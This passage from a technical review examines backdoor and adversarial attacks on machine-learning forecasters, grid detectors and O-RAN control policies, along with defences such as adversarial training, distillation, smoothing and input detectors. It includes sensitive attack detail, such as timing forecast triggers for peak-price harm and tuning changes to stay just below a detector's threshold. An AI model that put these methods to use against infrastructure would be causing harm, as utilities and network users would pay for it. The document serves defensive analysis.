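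Half of the poisoned records were days that already led to costly decisions, and half were the days least like them. The paper does not give the share of training data that the attack altered. This is a serious gap, because that share largely determines how hard the poisoning would be for someone who doesn't control the whole training process.

Without the trigger, the backdoored model's average error was about 4% to 6% higher than a clean model's on the three larger networks and about 16% higher on the smallest. An operator who had also trained a clean model might notice the larger difference, but one who bought the backdoored model would have nothing to compare it with.

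Chen and colleagues tested three uses of the forecast. Voltage control limits power losses and keeps voltages within 5% of their normal value. Economic dispatch schedules batteries and power purchases at the lowest cost. The combined task does both and also schedules electric-car charging. The table compares GridTroj with BadTime and with BackTime, an earlier backdoor for short forecasts. "Excess" is how much worse the result was than with a perfect forecast, and "violations" is the rate of voltages outside the limits. Both are averages over the four networks.

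| Task | Measure | Clean model | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | Excess | 11.0% | 46.2% | 59.9% | 87.3% |
| Voltage control | Violations | 0.12% | 0.43% | 0.58% | 0.80% |
| Economic dispatch | Excess | 1.3% | 13.3% | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| Economic dispatch | Violations | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.18% | 0.28% |
| Combined | Excess | 3.1% | 17.2% | 19.9% | 27.8% |
| Combined | Violations | 0.14% | 0.30% | 0.40% | 0.48% |

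The score for voltage control adds lost power to a penalty for bad voltages, so its excess is not a rise in cost. Voltage violations increased several-fold but stayed below 1% on average, so the clearest harm is financial.

In one example of the combined task, the false forecast overstated solar power, so the batteries charged too little beforehand, the network had to buy electricity at peak prices, and evening car charging was cut back or interrupted. When the simulated operator could not reduce charging in real time, the scheduling software found no solution within the network's limits. The transformer and capacitor settings that control voltage did not change.

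### Why the largest forecast error may not do the most harm

A forecast error costs money only if it changes a decision. An operator that expects 2 MW more wind power than it gets may have to buy the difference, and the same error costs more at some hours than at others.

| When the forecast is too high | Total forecast error | Price of replacement power | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours around midday | 6 MWh | $50 per MWh | $300 |
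| One hour at the evening peak | 2 MWh | $400 per MWh | $800 |

An evening attack costs the operator more than twice as much as a midday one, even though the midday attack causes the largest forecast error. The evening attack also changes fewer values, which makes it harder to spot.

The simulations support this reasoning. In the combined task, for forecast changes of the same size, GridTroj did 74% more harm than BackTime and 47% more than BadTime. Removing the planning stage, which chooses the target and decides what to poison, reduced the excess from 27.8% to 17.7%.

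The evidence is weaker on how an outsider would carry out the attack. Chen and colleagues call it a black-box attack, but the method trains the forecaster and the trigger generator together, which fits a dishonest supplier much better than an outsider. The simulation also fixed the car-charging plan and all switching decisions a day ahead, so an operator who updated the forecast during the day could avoid some of the cost.

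### BadTime and outsourced training

*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a company sends its data and model design to an outside training service run by the attacker. The attacker can change the data and the training procedure to plant a backdoor, but not the design, which the company can inspect. Later, the attacker triggers the backdoor by tampering with a few sensors or a data feed.

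The attack poisons 10% of the training samples by default and still works with 1%. Half or more of the poisoned samples have true outcomes very unlike the attacker's chosen curve, and the rest have outcomes that resemble it. If all the poisoned samples were of one type, the model might link the curve to whatever else they have in common instead of to the trigger.

The trigger overwrites 14 consecutive values in each of two inputs, or 28 of the 672 values in a model that reads seven inputs over 96 hours. The trigger is fixed after training, so it would be easier to deliver than GridTroj's, which the attacker has to compute from recent readings.

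Xiang and colleagues tested six forecasting models on seven datasets. Five concern electricity, including transformer loads and the consumption of 321 customers. The distance between the forecast and the attacker's curve, measured on scaled data, averaged about 0.72 for clean models, 0.67 for BackTime and 0.29 for BadTime. BadTime's error on clean inputs was only 0.7% higher than a clean model's. BadTime also partly controlled a 720-hour (30-day) forecast, where the distance was 0.51, compared with 0.86 for BackTime and 0.96 for a clean model.

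This is good evidence that a small trigger can steer a long forecast. The paper also warns of widespread blackouts, but its tests measured only the effect on forecasts. *Mind the Intention* partly fills that gap with a comparison in which BadTime did less harm than the attack designed around the operator's decisions.

A customer who receives a backdoored model can weaken the backdoor by fine-tuning, which means briefly retraining the model on clean data. On three datasets, fine-tuning with 5% of the original training data removed 18% to 52% of the backdoor's effect, and using half the data removed 86% to 95%. Ordinary forecast accuracy hardly changed, so the customer could not use it to tell whether the backdoor was gone. Regular retraining can also help the defender, provided the new data are clean.

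### Bought control policies in mobile networks

Some xApps choose actions instead of making predictions. Developers can train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions, receives a score for each and gradually learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next action. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, argue that this training costs more than individual operators can afford, so operators will buy finished policies from outside suppliers. They say this market is growing but give no figures.

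A supplier may deliver the policy as a sealed program that the operator can run but cannot inspect or retrain. A policy with a backdoor can pass the operator's admission checks and acceptance tests, then take a harmful action, such as giving phones too little capacity, when the trigger appears in the measurements. Uddin and colleagues report that Lacava and others had already shown on a real O-RAN testbed that such backdoors are feasible.

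ORAN-DEFEND leaves the policy alone and cleans the measurements before the policy reads them. The operator first records normal operation in a trusted test cell. Measurements such as data rate, error rate and signal strength tend to rise and fall together, so most of their variation follows a few patterns, which together form what mathematicians call a subspace. The defence keeps only the part of each new input that fits those patterns:

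cleaned input = μ + UUᵀ(s − μ).

Here s is the input, μ is the average of the clean recordings, and the columns of U are the main patterns. An alarm also sounds when the size of the discarded part exceeds 99% of the sizes measured on the clean recordings.

Take two measurements that are normally equal. The true values are 2 and 2, and the attacker adds one of two triggers.

| Trigger | What arrives | After cleaning | Size of the discarded part |
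|---|---|---|---|
| Raise one value and lower the other by 1 | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 1.41 |
| Raise both by 1 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 0 |

The defence completely removes the first trigger but cannot see the second, because it looks like normal variation.

### How well does the cleaning work?

Uddin and colleagues tested four published ways of planting a backdoor in a policy. TrojDRL and BadRL alter what the policy observes while it learns, and SleeperNets and Q-Incept alter the stored records it learns from. The policy's input was eight measurements at each of 20 time steps, taken from a recorded O-RAN dataset. Its only two actions were to maintain service quality or degrade it.

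In the main test, the researchers confined every trigger to the part of the input that the defence discards. The defence restored the policy's full score against all four attacks and prevented at least 99.5% of the harmful choices. In a harder test, the trigger lowered data rates and raised error rates, as poor radio conditions would. The table compares how much of the lost score ORAN-DEFEND and an autoencoder trained on normal measurements each recovered.

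| Attack | Size of the part outside the normal patterns, relative to the whole trigger | Recovery with ORAN-DEFEND | Recovery with an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

An attacker who knew about the defence would choose a trigger that follows the normal patterns, so the harder test is the better guide to how well the defence works. ORAN-DEFEND's alarm was also little better than guessing against the three attacks it failed to stop. The autoencoder did much better, but none of the attacks was designed to evade it.

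The defence also depends on clean recordings. When triggers contaminated 10% of them, recovery from BadRL in the harder test fell from 99.9% to zero, because the defence had learned the trigger as a normal pattern.

The scores are a poor measure of the effect on phone service. A fixed penalty for each harmful choice accounts for nearly all of the damage recorded. Under attack, the policy scored −4.91 with a penalty of 0.12 per choice and −0.16 with no penalty. The same action was also correct in every normal situation, so a defence that replaced all measurements with their average might have scored well, although it would make a real controller useless. A test on a live controller with several useful actions would be much more informative.

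A trigger may also be a series of individually harmless events, so that no single input looks odd. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that searches for such triggers before the operator puts a policy into service. The program tries sequences of actions in a simulator, concentrating on those that make the policy perform badly, and does not need the policy's parameters or training data. In simulated O-RAN networks with well-hidden backdoors, it raised the rate of finding triggers by more than 61 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that it can miss rare triggers, so a search that finds nothing does not prove that a bought policy is safe.

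### Learning from many sites without collecting their data

Smart-meter readings can reveal when people are at home and which appliances they use. Federated learning lets a utility train a model without collecting those readings. A central server sends the current model to the meters or sites, which train it on their own data and send back only the changes to its parameters. The server averages these changes, applies the result and starts another round. *Federated Learning for Smart Grid* (Zhang, Rath and colleagues, 2024) describes research systems of this kind for forecasting load and solar power, and for detecting electricity theft and false grid measurements.

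The server never sees the training data, so it can't check them. A hostile site can train on false records or simply invent an update. Suppose nine honest sites want to change one parameter by 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2. Their average is 1.0. A tenth site sends −11, and the average of all ten becomes

(9 − 11) / 10 = −0.2.

An attacker controlling one site out of ten has reversed the direction of learning. If nothing limits the size of an update, the attacker can set the average update to any value.

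The median is the middle value, or the average of the middle two. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, in this example one from each end.

| The tenth site sends | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −11 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.975 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.975 |

Both methods limit the effect of the extreme value. But the trimmed mean is the same whether the hostile site sends −11 or 0.8, so a modestly false value does as much harm here as an extreme one. The shift of 0.025 is small, but an attacker can repeat it in every round. The survey describes an attack called "A little is enough", in which hostile sites send updates that differ only slightly from the average. Another attack targets the trimmed mean directly, but its updates differ enough from honest ones that advanced defences can detect them fairly easily.

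Other methods compare whole updates instead of one parameter at a time. Krum picks the update with the smallest total squared distance from the others, and the geometric median finds a point close to all of them. Many such defences work only if hostile sites are in the minority. Backdoors are particularly hard to defend against because the hostile updates can closely resemble honest ones. Hostile sites can also split the trigger among themselves, so that each site's update looks less suspicious.

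Zhang and colleagues found that most grid research had tested attacks designed for centralised learning. One study they reviewed showed that scaling local data or adding random noise could significantly reduce the accuracy of a federated forecasting model. Zhang's group released FedGridShield, an open-source framework that implements newer attacks and defences for other researchers to test on grid systems.

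### Honest sites also differ

Robust averaging works best when honest updates are similar, but electricity customers differ. Suppose all ten sites are honest and three have many solar panels. Seven sites send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, while the three solar sites each send −1.0. The ordinary average is 0.4. The median is 0.95, so the solar sites have little effect on the new model, which may forecast their demand badly. The trimmed mean is 0.475 because it discards only one of the three solar updates.

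A stricter filter might reject the solar sites as attackers, while a looser one would leave more room for real attackers, who could imitate a site with unusual demand. Filtering is also harder in systems that protect privacy by encrypting the updates. The server sees only their total, so it can't find the median or discard extreme values without further cryptography.

Grouping similar sites before averaging would keep unusual customers from being outweighed, but it would also give each site more influence within its group. If one of the three solar sites were hostile, it would supply a third of its group's updates instead of a tenth of the total.

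## Which ways of hardening the models hold up?

Adversarial training has the best record of the methods tested, but it protects mainly against changes that resemble the ones used in training. Defensive distillation worked against small changes on a radio testbed, but a later attack using a surrogate model and larger changes overcame it. Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee only against changes up to a certain size, which a sender who can pad packets can easily exceed.

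### Training on the attacker's inputs

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on real records. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest loss after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

minimise over θ the average of [the largest L(f(x + d), y) with ‖d‖ ≤ ε].

In practice, the operator runs a few steps of PGD against the current model to find a harmful d for each record, then updates the parameters so that the model labels the altered records correctly. The operator repeats this because the updated model has new weak points.

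The transformer alarm from the first section shows the drawback of this. By changing each reading by up to 0.1, the attacker could lower the alarm's score by 0.20. The faulty transformer scored only 0.17, so the attack could silence the alarm. Changing the constant in the formula from −0.28 to −0.24 would raise that score to 0.21. The attack could then lower it only to 0.01, and the alarm would still sound. But every healthy transformer that used to score between −0.04 and 0 would cause a false alarm. A neural network can reshape its decision boundary more freely, but it often faces a similar trade-off.

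Adversarial training takes 8 to 10 times as much computing as normal training, according to an estimate cited in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022). The paper also describes two versions that need less computing. Adversarial retraining makes one batch of altered records, adds it to the original data and trains the model again. Adversarial fine-tuning starts with normal training and uses altered records only in the last rounds. None of these methods slows down the finished model, which is a large advantage for an xApp.

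### Must the training examples be possible?

Attacks that follow a network's rules run more slowly than PGD and take more work to build. Operators would save a lot of effort if training on PGD's records, which could not occur on a real network, also protected against attacks that follow the rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether it does on detectors of botnet traffic, which comes from computers that criminals control remotely.

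The researchers' realistic attack, FENCE, changes the most influential feature and then adjusts related features so that the record still meets their list of rules. All the FENCE records met these rules, and none of the PGD records did. FENCE took 0.95 seconds per record, and PGD took 0.12 seconds.

The table shows results for three recordings from a public dataset. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random botnet record as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

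| Recording | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, trained on PGD records | AUC, trained on FENCE records | Caught under FENCE, ordinary training | Caught under FENCE, either hardened model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 97.54% | 97.30% | 96.61% | 0% | 100% |
| Rbot | 63.52% | 63.52% | 59.64% | 84.85% | 100% |
| Virut | 79.96% | 78.75% | 71.91% | 70.84% | 100% |

Training on the impossible records protected the detectors as well as training on the possible ones, probably because both attacks pushed records in nearly the same direction. Both also made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic. Training on the impossible records also reduced the detectors' ordinary performance, measured by AUC, less, possibly because the version of PGD used in training stopped as soon as a record fooled the model and so made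 milder changes.

The perfect scores call for caution because the attack altered only botnet records, so a detector that flagged every record would also have scored 100%. AUC does not show how much normal traffic the hardened models flagged. The paper's text also gives slightly lower figures than its table, including a robust accuracy of 99.70%. On the Rbot recording, the detector was not much better than guessing even before the attack.

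A test on Windows malware had the opposite result. The realistic attack, AIMED, altered program files and ran them in an isolated environment to check that they still worked.

| Records used in retraining | Met the researchers' list of rules | Malware caught under AIMED |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2, a search that respects the listed rules | 100% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 95.24% |

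Training on the MoEvA2 records did not help, even though they satisfied every listed rule. Nobody could be sure of turning them back into working programs. Using four times as many PGD or MoEvA2 records made no difference either. Both attacks moved records a much shorter distance than AIMED did, and in quite a different direction. The comparison was a little unfair to PGD, because the detector was a random forest, which has no gradient, so the researchers had to compute the PGD records on a separate neural network.

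AIMED took 45 seconds per program, over 20,000 times as long as PGD. An operator could reasonably try the records that are faster to generate first, if it then tests the hardened model with an attack that produces real traffic. For traffic classifiers, that test requires sending altered packets, which even FENCE did not do, since it altered only features.

### Choosing a budget for power models

Tian and colleagues report that adversarial training also made their power-quality model more robust. Voltage signals, unlike pixels, have no fixed range, so it is hard to set a reasonable limit on how much each value may change. They limited the overall size of the change instead. If that limit is too high, the model may learn to ignore real disturbances, because a brief sag is itself a small change in the signal.

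Other work has used adversarial training and game theory to make load forecasters more resilient. Forecasters are particularly difficult to protect because they are supposed to respond to the weather. If demand rises by 100 MW for every degree Fahrenheit that the temperature falls, an attacker who falsifies the temperature by 4°F can shift an accurate model's forecast by 400 MW.

| Forecaster's response | Error under attack | Error on a day that really is 10°F colder, with no attack |
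|---|---|---|
| 100 MW per degree | 400 MW | 0 MW |
| 50 MW per degree | 200 MW | 500 MW |

Halving the forecaster's response to weather data halves the harm from the attack but makes the forecast worse on days when demand is high. A forecaster that also used recent demand could recover some of the lost accuracy. Better protection for the weather feed would avoid the trade-off.

The evidence is discouraging for detectors of false grid measurements. In the simulations by Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor described earlier, neither of two forms of adversarial training enabled the detector to catch any attack from someone who knew the detector completely. That attacker could choose among many combinations of false angles, and the training probably covered only a few of them.

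### Defensive distillation

Distillation trains one model to imitate another. Its original purpose was to make models smaller, but the defensive version keeps the same size and tries to make the output less sensitive to small changes. The operator first trains a "teacher", which divides its raw scores z by a number T, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities:

probability of label i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

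If the teacher model scores a radio signal 6 for "jammed" and 2 for "normal", the probabilities are 98% and 2% at temperature T = 1, but 55% and 45% at T = 20. The operator then trains a "student" model to match these softer probabilities and puts only the student into service. In Chiejina and colleagues' version, matching the teacher had a 90% weight in the student's loss, and matching the true label had 10%.

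In the original version of the defence, the student also trains at a high temperature and then runs at T = 1. This pushes its output probabilities extremely close to 0 or 1, where a small change in the input hardly affects them, so FGSM and PGD have almost no gradient to follow. But the student's decision boundary may be nearly where it was before. An attacker can train a surrogate model to get a usable gradient, and the input changes found with it may also fool the student.

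### Why two O-RAN tests disagree

Chiejina and colleagues tested distillation on their jamming detectors. Under FGSM and PGD attacks, it restored accuracy to 96% for the detector that reads spectrograms and 98.3% for the one that reads four measurements. The detectors had scored about 98% without any attack or defence. Data speeds on the testbed also returned to roughly normal. Adversarial training helped the spectrogram detector very little and the other somewhat more.

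In December 2025, Gajjar and colleagues reported that their black-box attack overcame both distillation and adversarial training. They counted an attack as successful when it cut accuracy to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Adversarial training was the stronger defence for the spectrogram detector, forcing the attacker to increase the average change to a spectrogram by 0.16, compared with only 0.05 for distillation.

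| | Chiejina and colleagues | Gajjar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker computed changes | With full knowledge of a model | On a surrogate trained from observed labels |
| Largest budget | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Budgets used for adversarial training | 0.02 only | Seven, from 0.02 to 0.5 |
| Better defence for spectrograms | Distillation | Adversarial training |

These differences explain most of the disagreement. At a budget of 0.1, the universal perturbation from Gajjar and colleagues barely affected even the undefended detector, so their result does not show that distillation fails at the budgets Chiejina and colleagues used in 2024. The 2024 result is also weak evidence that distillation works, because FGSM and PGD rely on the gradient, which distillation can hide. Chiejina and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the attacks on the distilled model, and they left stronger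 methods such as the Carlini–Wagner attack for later work. Carlini and Wagner had already defeated defensive distillation on image classifiers in 2017.

The two tests of adversarial training were not equivalent either. In the 2024 test, the model was trained on changes of 0.02 and then tested on changes up to five times as large. Gajjar and colleagues used DenseNet, the same surrogate the attacker used, to compute seven altered versions of each of 1,500 ordinary training samples, 10,500 in total. A real operator would not know which surrogate an attacker had chosen, so the defence might do worse in practice.

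Even this better version failed when the average change reached about 0.35, which is very large if pixels run from 0 to 1. Chiejina and colleagues could see the difference in a spectrogram at a perturbation budget of 0.03, though people would not normally check a new spectrogram every half second. On the power-saving rApp, adversarial training was generally better at stopping the attacker from forcing a chosen action. Distillation was better at small budgets but inconsistent at large ones.

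### Cleaning the input first

Purification is meant to remove the attacker's change before the model processes the input. ORAN-DEFEND, described in the previous section, is a simple example because it keeps only the part of the measurements that fits normal patterns. A more flexible purifier uses a diffusion model, the kind of generator in *NetDiffuser*. It adds enough random noise to mask the attacker's small change, then removes the noise step by step, which should leave a similar signal without the attacker's pattern.

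The amount of noise is a compromise between hiding the attack and preserving the real signal. Suppose a classifier of grid events takes voltages scaled so that the normal peak is 1, and an attacker changes each reading by 0.02. Noise of about 0.1 would hide the change, but it could also hide a real dip of 0.05 that lasts for only a few readings. The generator might then replace the dip with normal voltage, causing the classifier to miss the event. Rare faults are most at risk, because the generator was trained on few examples of them.

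Purification also takes time. Chiejina and colleagues' spectrogram detector used 546 of the 1,000 milliseconds available to an xApp, which leaves 454 for purification. A purifier that needed 50 steps of 10 milliseconds each would take 500 milliseconds, which is too slow. The delay would not matter for a classifier that labels grid events for engineers to study later.

An attacker who knows about the purifier P will look for a change d that survives it by maximising L(f(P(x + d)), y). The purifier's random noise makes this search harder, but the attacker can average the results of many runs. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this kind of reasoning to break several published defences for image classifiers. A purifier's success at removing changes computed on the classifier alone is therefore weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who knows about it.

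### Certificates and their limits

Randomised smoothing replaces a model's single answer with a vote. The operator makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and runs the model on all of them. The most common label wins. If there are two labels and the winner has a probability of at least p, no attacker can change the result without moving the input by more than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

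Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a value must be to exceed a share p of normally distributed values. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so with σ = 0.25 the radius R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The formula comes from the worst case, a flat decision boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.32, away, and an attacker has to push the input that far before half of the copies fall on the wrong side. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no other shape of boundary is worse. This guarantee, called a certificate, covers every possible attack within the radius.

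The weakness is that the radius, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is small. A spectrogram of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 values, so changing each by 0.1 gives 12.8, or 40 times the radius. The detector that reads four measurements takes 60 values, four at each of 15 times. Changing each of those by 0.1 gives 0.77, still more than twice the radius.

Padding makes the problem worse. Suppose a traffic classifier divides packet sizes by 1,500 bytes to scale them from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.32 then corresponds to 480 bytes.

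| What the sender does | Total change | Covered by the certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 100 bytes to each of 20 packets | 0.30 | Yes |
| Adds 200 bytes to each of 20 packets | 0.60 | No |
| Adds 500 bytes to one packet | 0.33 | No |
| Puts one small dummy packet before a flow whose sizes alternate between 100 and 1,500 bytes | 2.95 over the next ten places | No |

The dummy packet has such a large effect because it moves every later packet one place along the list, so the classifier compares large packets with small ones. The sender has to transmit perhaps 100 extra bytes. The certificate doesn't cover any of these flows, though the classifier may still label them correctly. More noise would increase the radius, but noise with a standard deviation of 1,500 bytes would make the packet sizes meaningless.

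A useful certificate for traffic would limit something that burdens the attacker, such as the total bytes or delay added. Another approach would be a detector whose suspicion score never falls when a flow gains bytes or packets, so that padding could not help an intruder evade it. Such a detector could not use features like mean packet size, which an intruder can lower by adding small packets.

Smoothing is also slow, because the operator has to run the model on many copies to estimate p well. If 100 copies all get the same label, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.38. If 1,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to 0.62. Chiejina and colleagues' smaller model takes 2.35 milliseconds per run, so 1,000 runs one after another would take 2.35 seconds, though running many copies at once would reduce that. Gajjar and colleagues chose to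 test only distillation and adversarial training because neither adds any delay.

### The energy cost of a defence

In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (August 2026) measured the electricity used by Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence against poisoning. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A poisoned record can corrupt only the model trained on its part.

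This gives a certificate of its own. If 15 models vote 11 to 4 for a label, an attacker has to change the votes of at least four models to change the result, so three poisoned records cannot be enough. The tests went far beyond that limit, since poisoning 5% of 50,000 training images would mean 2,500 bad records, enough to reach all 15 models. The results therefore show only how the method performed against one particular attack.

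| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| 15 models, up to 15% of the data poisoned | Accuracy about 80%; the attack's intended errors occurred in under 1% of cases |
| 15 models, 40% poisoned | Accuracy still about 80%; intended errors in 28% of cases |
| 500 models, 5% poisoned | Accuracy about 50%; over 200 watt-hours more than with 15 models |

The extra energy raised consumption by more than 10%, which suggests a total of roughly 2 kilowatt-hours per run, about what a 1-kilowatt heater uses in two hours. The share of poisoned data had no clear effect on consumption. The higher energy use also came with a worse model, since each of the 500 models had very little training data.

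These figures are a poor guide to the energy bill of a mobile network, because the researchers ran their tests on desktop computers with ordinary photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They give no energy figure for a single undefended model, so the extra energy the defence uses is unknown. They also point out that a defence may have a recognisable pattern of power use, from which an attacker could identify it.

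Delay could be a greater obstacle. If an xApp ran 15 models in sequence rather than a single model, the time taken by the detector that reads four measurements would rise from 56 milliseconds to about 89. The spectrogram detector's time would rise from 0.55 seconds to about 1.16, which is too slow for the controller.

### Accuracy, delay and adaptive attacks

| Method and model | Effect on unaltered inputs | Extra delay per decision | Did the attack adapt to the defence? |
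|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, botnet detector | AUC down by 0 to 1.2 points with PGD records, 0.9 to 8.1 with FENCE records | None | Yes, apparently: the researchers ran FENCE on the hardened models |
| Adversarial training, jamming detector | No figure given | None | Partly: the attacker used a surrogate |
| Adversarial training, false-data detector | The fixed defences kept 89.5% to 98.9% accuracy on normal readings and ordinary false data | None | Yes, with full knowledge, and it always succeeded |
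| Distillation, jamming detector | Probably small: accuracy was 96% or more even under attack | None | Not clearly in 2024; partly in 2025, through a surrogate |
| Voting by 15 models, photographs | Accuracy about 80% | 14 more model runs | No |

Of the models here, only the botnet detector fully withstood an attack run against it, and that test did not measure false alarms. The result for the disguised VPN traffic described earlier is more typical. Retraining made that attack much less reliable but did not stop it.

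Adversarial training is the most practical choice for a controller that has to decide within a second, because it adds no delay. An operator can get more from it by training on changes that a real attacker could make and by repeating the attack on the finished model. The operator also needs to count how many legitimate flows or healthy machines the new model flags, since a detector can look robust just by raising more alarms.

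## Can false inputs be caught in operation, and what should happen next?

In tests on energy forecasts, one detector caught at least 91% of altered inputs, but the attackers had not designed their changes to evade it. In another test, an attacker who knew the detector's threshold more than doubled a forecast's error without setting off an alarm. Real attacks are rare, so most alarms will be false, and operators need a response that does little harm when nothing is wrong.

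### Signals a monitor can use

| Signal | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sources disagree | One false feed or meter | False values in most of the sources, or in a database they share |
| Readings break a physical relation | Values altered one at a time | Values altered together so that they still agree |
| The output changes a lot when the monitor shortens or slightly alters the input | Changes tuned to one exact input | Plain false readings, and changes designed to survive the test |
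| Inputs or errors drift away from their past pattern | A bias repeated over weeks | A brief attack, or a bias that also affects the readings used for checking |

Comparing sources works only while most of them are accurate. Suppose three counters report a cell's load as 90%, 88% and 40%. The monitor would flag the third. If an attacker falsifies two of them, so that the reports are 90%, 41% and 40%, the monitor would flag the accurate counter instead. A malicious xApp with write access to the controller's database could change all three reports at once, so at least one should reach the monitor without passing through that database.

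Checking readings against a physical relation, such as the link between a battery's charging power and its stored energy, can expose a single false reading. Like the grid's residual test, this check misses readings that an attacker alters together so that they still agree.

A monitor can also drop some of the input readings and check whether the forecast stays stable. A change computed with PGD often depends on the exact input, so dropping readings may spoil its effect and reveal the attack. This check misses an attacker who simply lowers every temperature by 4°F, because the forecast stays stable however the monitor shortens the input.

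Drift monitoring examines many decisions together. Suppose a forecaster's daily errors average zero with a standard deviation of 200 MW, and an attacker biases every forecast by 100 MW. No single day looks odd. The average error over n days has a standard deviation of 200/√n, so the bias reaches three standard deviations when

100 = 3 × 200/√n, which gives n = 36 days.

A bias of 50 MW would take 144 days to detect, or longer if errors on neighbouring days tend to be similar, as they often do. As with slow poisoning of training data, the alarm shows a change but not its cause.

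### Staying just below the threshold

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested an attacker who knows the forecaster, the detector and its threshold. The model forecast one customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead from the last 84 hourly readings. The attacker took repeated gradient steps to increase the forecast error and stopped just before the detector would raise an alarm.

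One detector was an autoencoder. The other measured the gap between new readings and earlier forecasts of them.

| Detector | False alarms | Average error, unaltered input | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 4 to 5 a month | 46.4 kW | 224.9 kW |
| Gap between readings and forecasts | 2 to 3 a year | 46.2 kW | 107.9 kW |

These errors came from forecasters that had already been adversarially trained. Anand and Pappas prefer the autoencoder because each unit of change to the input caused less forecast error. An operator would probably care more about the total error, which was twice as high with the autoencoder because it let much larger changes through. It also raised more false alarms. The attack tests covered only 50 points spread over a year, but they show clearly that a forecast can be wrong even when the detector raises no alarm.

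An attacker who doesn't know the forecaster's parameters can also scale the whole input up or down until the error is just below the threshold. On the same data, this caused about as much error as PGD with small or moderate steps. However, the calculation uses the customer's true future consumption, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

### A detector that shortens the input

Ma and colleagues' 2025 detector relies on pretrained forecasters' ability to accept inputs of different lengths. For example, it can split 480 hourly readings into the odd-numbered and even-numbered ones, make a forecast from each half, and measure how closely the two forecasts agree. It flags the input if they agree less than the forecast pairs from almost all unaltered inputs did during calibration. The operator doesn't need examples of attacks or changes to the forecaster.

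The table shows false alarms and then missed attacks for the black-box attack described earlier. Ranges cover different ways of shortening the input.

| Forecaster | Transformer oil temperature | Northern Illinois demand | Romanian demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 0–4.5%, 0–3.0% | 0.7–5.2%, 0.7–4.5% | 0%, 3.7–7.3% |
| TimeLLM | 7.2%, 8.7% | 3.5%, 0.9% | 1.0%, 2.0% |
| TimesFM | 2.9%, 1.9% | 3.9%, 1.0% | 0%, 0% |

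The detector also caught at least 99% of changes that FGSM, BIM and PGD computed with full knowledge of TimesFM. In the cases examined, about 30% of the altered inputs it missed did no measurable harm to the forecast. But the test sets were small. The one for TimeGPT and transformer temperature had only 66 unaltered inputs, so one false alarm adds 1.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate.

Ma and colleagues also report that the detector caught 99% of inputs from an attack they call adaptive, which altered only 40% of the time steps. But that attack was not tailored to the detector. A truly adaptive attacker would look for a change that pushes the forecasts from all the shortened versions in the same direction, so that they still agree. Randomly choosing how to shorten the input would make that search harder but, like the random noise in purification, would not prevent it.

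The detector can optionally update its threshold using inputs it has accepted, and it missed slightly fewer attacks in the tests when it did. However, an attacker could exploit these updates by sending inputs that only just pass, gradually lowering the level of agreement the detector requires.

### Repairing the input and checking the logs

Rejecting a suspicious input leaves the operator without a forecast. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), a team that includes several of the same researchers, therefore tried to repair such inputs in *Detect, Repair and Audit*. They used demand data from US regions and Romania, and records from individual customers. One of their two attacks queried the forecaster to find harmful changes, and the other generated abnormal readings that looked realistic.

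Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train seven small models together as a detector. Six each assess one kind of evidence, such as the time of day or how well the forecaster predicts the latest part of its own input. The seventh combines their results and accepts or rejects the input. The detector was measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. Half of the test inputs were altered, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 0.67. The best version, built around TimeLLM, scored 0.92 to 1.00, while versions built around TimesFM scored 0.78 to 0.99.

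In a comparison of ways to combine the evidence, this method caught 96.2% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. An ordinary neural network caught 94.8% with a false-alarm rate of 3.4%. Most of the performance therefore seems to come from the evidence itself, with a modest gain from reinforcement learning.

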